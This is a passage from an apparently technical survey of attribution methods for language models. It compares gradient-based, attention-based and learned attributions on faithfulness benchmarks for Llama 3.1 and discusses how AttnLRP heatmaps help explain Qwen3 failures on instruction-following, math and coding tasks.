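Whether gradient × input fails also depends on the size of the components. When Arora and colleagues ranked single MLP neurons in Llama on eight grammar and arithmetic tasks, gradient × input averaged 1.49 and integrated gradients averaged 1.47. A single neuron changes the hidden state less than a whole block does, so a linear estimate of its effect should be more accurate. Integrated gradients still led on compactness, 0.60 to 0.48.

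*Matryoshka Attribution*, the researchers' own method, uses gradient descent to learn a ranking of components. Each training step randomly chooses how many components to keep, blends the rest towards their activations from the other prompt, and adjusts the ranking scores to preserve the answer. The researchers prove that the first step gives, on average, a weighted form of integrated gradients. Without this learning, the method scored 1.33, about the same as expected gradients, so the rest of its lead comes from optimising almost the same quantity that the benchmark measures.

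### Removing words from a prompt

Tests of word attributions have the same weakness as deletion tests on images, because a sentence with missing words is unlike the text a model was trained on. *Soft* tests try to reduce this problem by treating each word's score, between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping its embedding. One version keeps the high-scoring words and measures how well this preserves the model's next-token probabilities. The other removes them and measures how much the probabilities change.

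*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found that these faithfulness tests favor methods that give high scores to everything. On film reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 words, while the plain gradient's scores kept 21. In the version of the test that keeps high-scoring words, random scores beat the gradient's by 0.132 to 0.087.

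They correct this by raising all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.25 keep 53% of the words on average. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the scores become 0.9 and 0.5, which keep 70%. The corrected test repeats this for shares from 5% to 95% and takes the area under the curve. For answers longer than a label, it scores every fifth generated token and averages the results.

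The table shows averages for Llama 3.1 8B over five data sets in the soft tests and three in the hard tests. The hard tests, deletion and insertion, are scored by how often the predicted label differs from the original. *Value Zeroing* reruns the model with each token's value vectors set to zero. *Grad-ELLM*, by Huang and Chan, combines the gradient at the attention output with the match between query and key.

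| Method | Soft, keeping top words (higher is better) | Soft, removing top words (higher is better) | Hard deletion (higher is better) | Hard insertion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.231 | 0.213 |
| Plain gradient | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.246 | 0.152 |
| Gradient × input | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.265 | 0.144 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.245 | 0.153 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.887 | 0.266 | 0.142 |
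| Attention weights | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.276 | 0.152 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.286 | 0.150 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.269 | 0.175 |

The methods' ranking changes from column to column. Value Zeroing ranks best on hard deletion but does worse than random on soft removal. Grad-ELLM ranks best on soft removal but is the weakest method on insertion apart from random.

The averages also depend on the choice of datasets and the design of the test. The soft-removal score can exceed 1, and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it ranges from about 1.6 to 2.4 across all methods. Without BoolQ, Value Zeroing and attention weights lead with 0.57, and Grad-ELLM drops to 0.55. Grad-ELLM also falls from first to seventh of nine methods when the test holds the attention weights at their original values, so that the model can't redirect its attention to the remaining words.

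The gradient methods beat random scores in all four columns, but Huang and Chan found that most methods beat random scores in the soft tests only when the expected share of words is above about half. They don't know whether this is because the model needs context to do the task at all or because the methods put the top few words in the wrong order. Either way, the tests give little support for reading a heatmap as a short list of the words that decided an answer.

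### Explaining real mistakes

Tan and colleagues studied whether attributions help people understand failures on ordinary benchmarks. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on instruction following (IFEval), mathematics (MATH), programming (EvalPlus) and long tasks for agents (GAIA2). Four other language models proposed the first wrong token in each answer, and people checked the proposals. The researchers compared this token with an alternative that had to put the answer back on a correct path, using AttnLRP to attribute the difference between the two tokens' logits to the input.

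Only 17% to 21% of failures on three of the benchmarks, and 41% on MATH, yielded a usable pair of tokens, so most never reached this stage. On IFEval and GAIA2, the most common obstacle was that no single replacement token corrected the answer. The method therefore covers only mistakes that depend on one token, and these may be easier to explain than the rest.

For a prompt that asked for an itinerary without commas, the plain gradient gave the strongest signals to words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while AttnLRP gave more weight to "not allowed" and "commas". AttnLRP's heatmap showed that the word "commas" counted too little against writing a comma in the smallest model, but had clear negative relevance in a larger one.

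A masking test on 60 failures supports the preference for modified gradients. The researchers masked the highest-ranked input tokens until the wrong token was no longer the model's top choice. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with a variant based on Ali and colleagues' rules, and 3.7 with a standard gradient method, which also failed in 3.3% of cases. The test counts any change in the top choice as a success, so the new token could also be wrong.

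The researchers found no clue in the input attribution heatmaps for 23 of 57 failures from IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH. For these, they traced relevance between hidden states, layer by layer. In one case, the model had to repeat a request and then answer it. After repeating the request, it kept copying the prompt and wrote the next word, "First", instead of answering. The heatmap showed strong evidence for both continuations, but the trace showed that the correct one was stronger at layer 16 and the wrong one became stronger in later layers.

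Even then, many of the MATH failures remained unexplained. In one, the model was calculating $1.0175^{20}$ and had correctly written 1.4, but chose 0 instead of 1 as the next digit. A map of relevant tokens can show that the model used the right numbers, but not where its arithmetic went wrong. Tan and colleagues suggest that finding the error would require analyzing single neurons.

The explanations also depend on who reads the maps. Two annotators judged whether each attribution explained the failure. Before discussing their definitions, they agreed on 71% of the IFEval cases, 50% of the MATH cases and 47% of the EvalPlus cases. After the discussion, they agreed on 88% of a set of EvalPlus cases.

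Tan and colleagues also ran larger models on the smallest model's IFEval failures. The larger models mostly preferred the right token, and the relevance of the instructions shifted from supporting the mistake, or being neutral, to opposing it. The researchers take this as evidence that scaling fixes the failures for the right reasons. Some of the shift is automatic, however, because the relevance scores add up, at least approximately, to the logit difference, which had also moved towards the right token. But part of that change was attributed to the instructions, which is more informative because a model that had merely learned to avoid commas might not have shown this.
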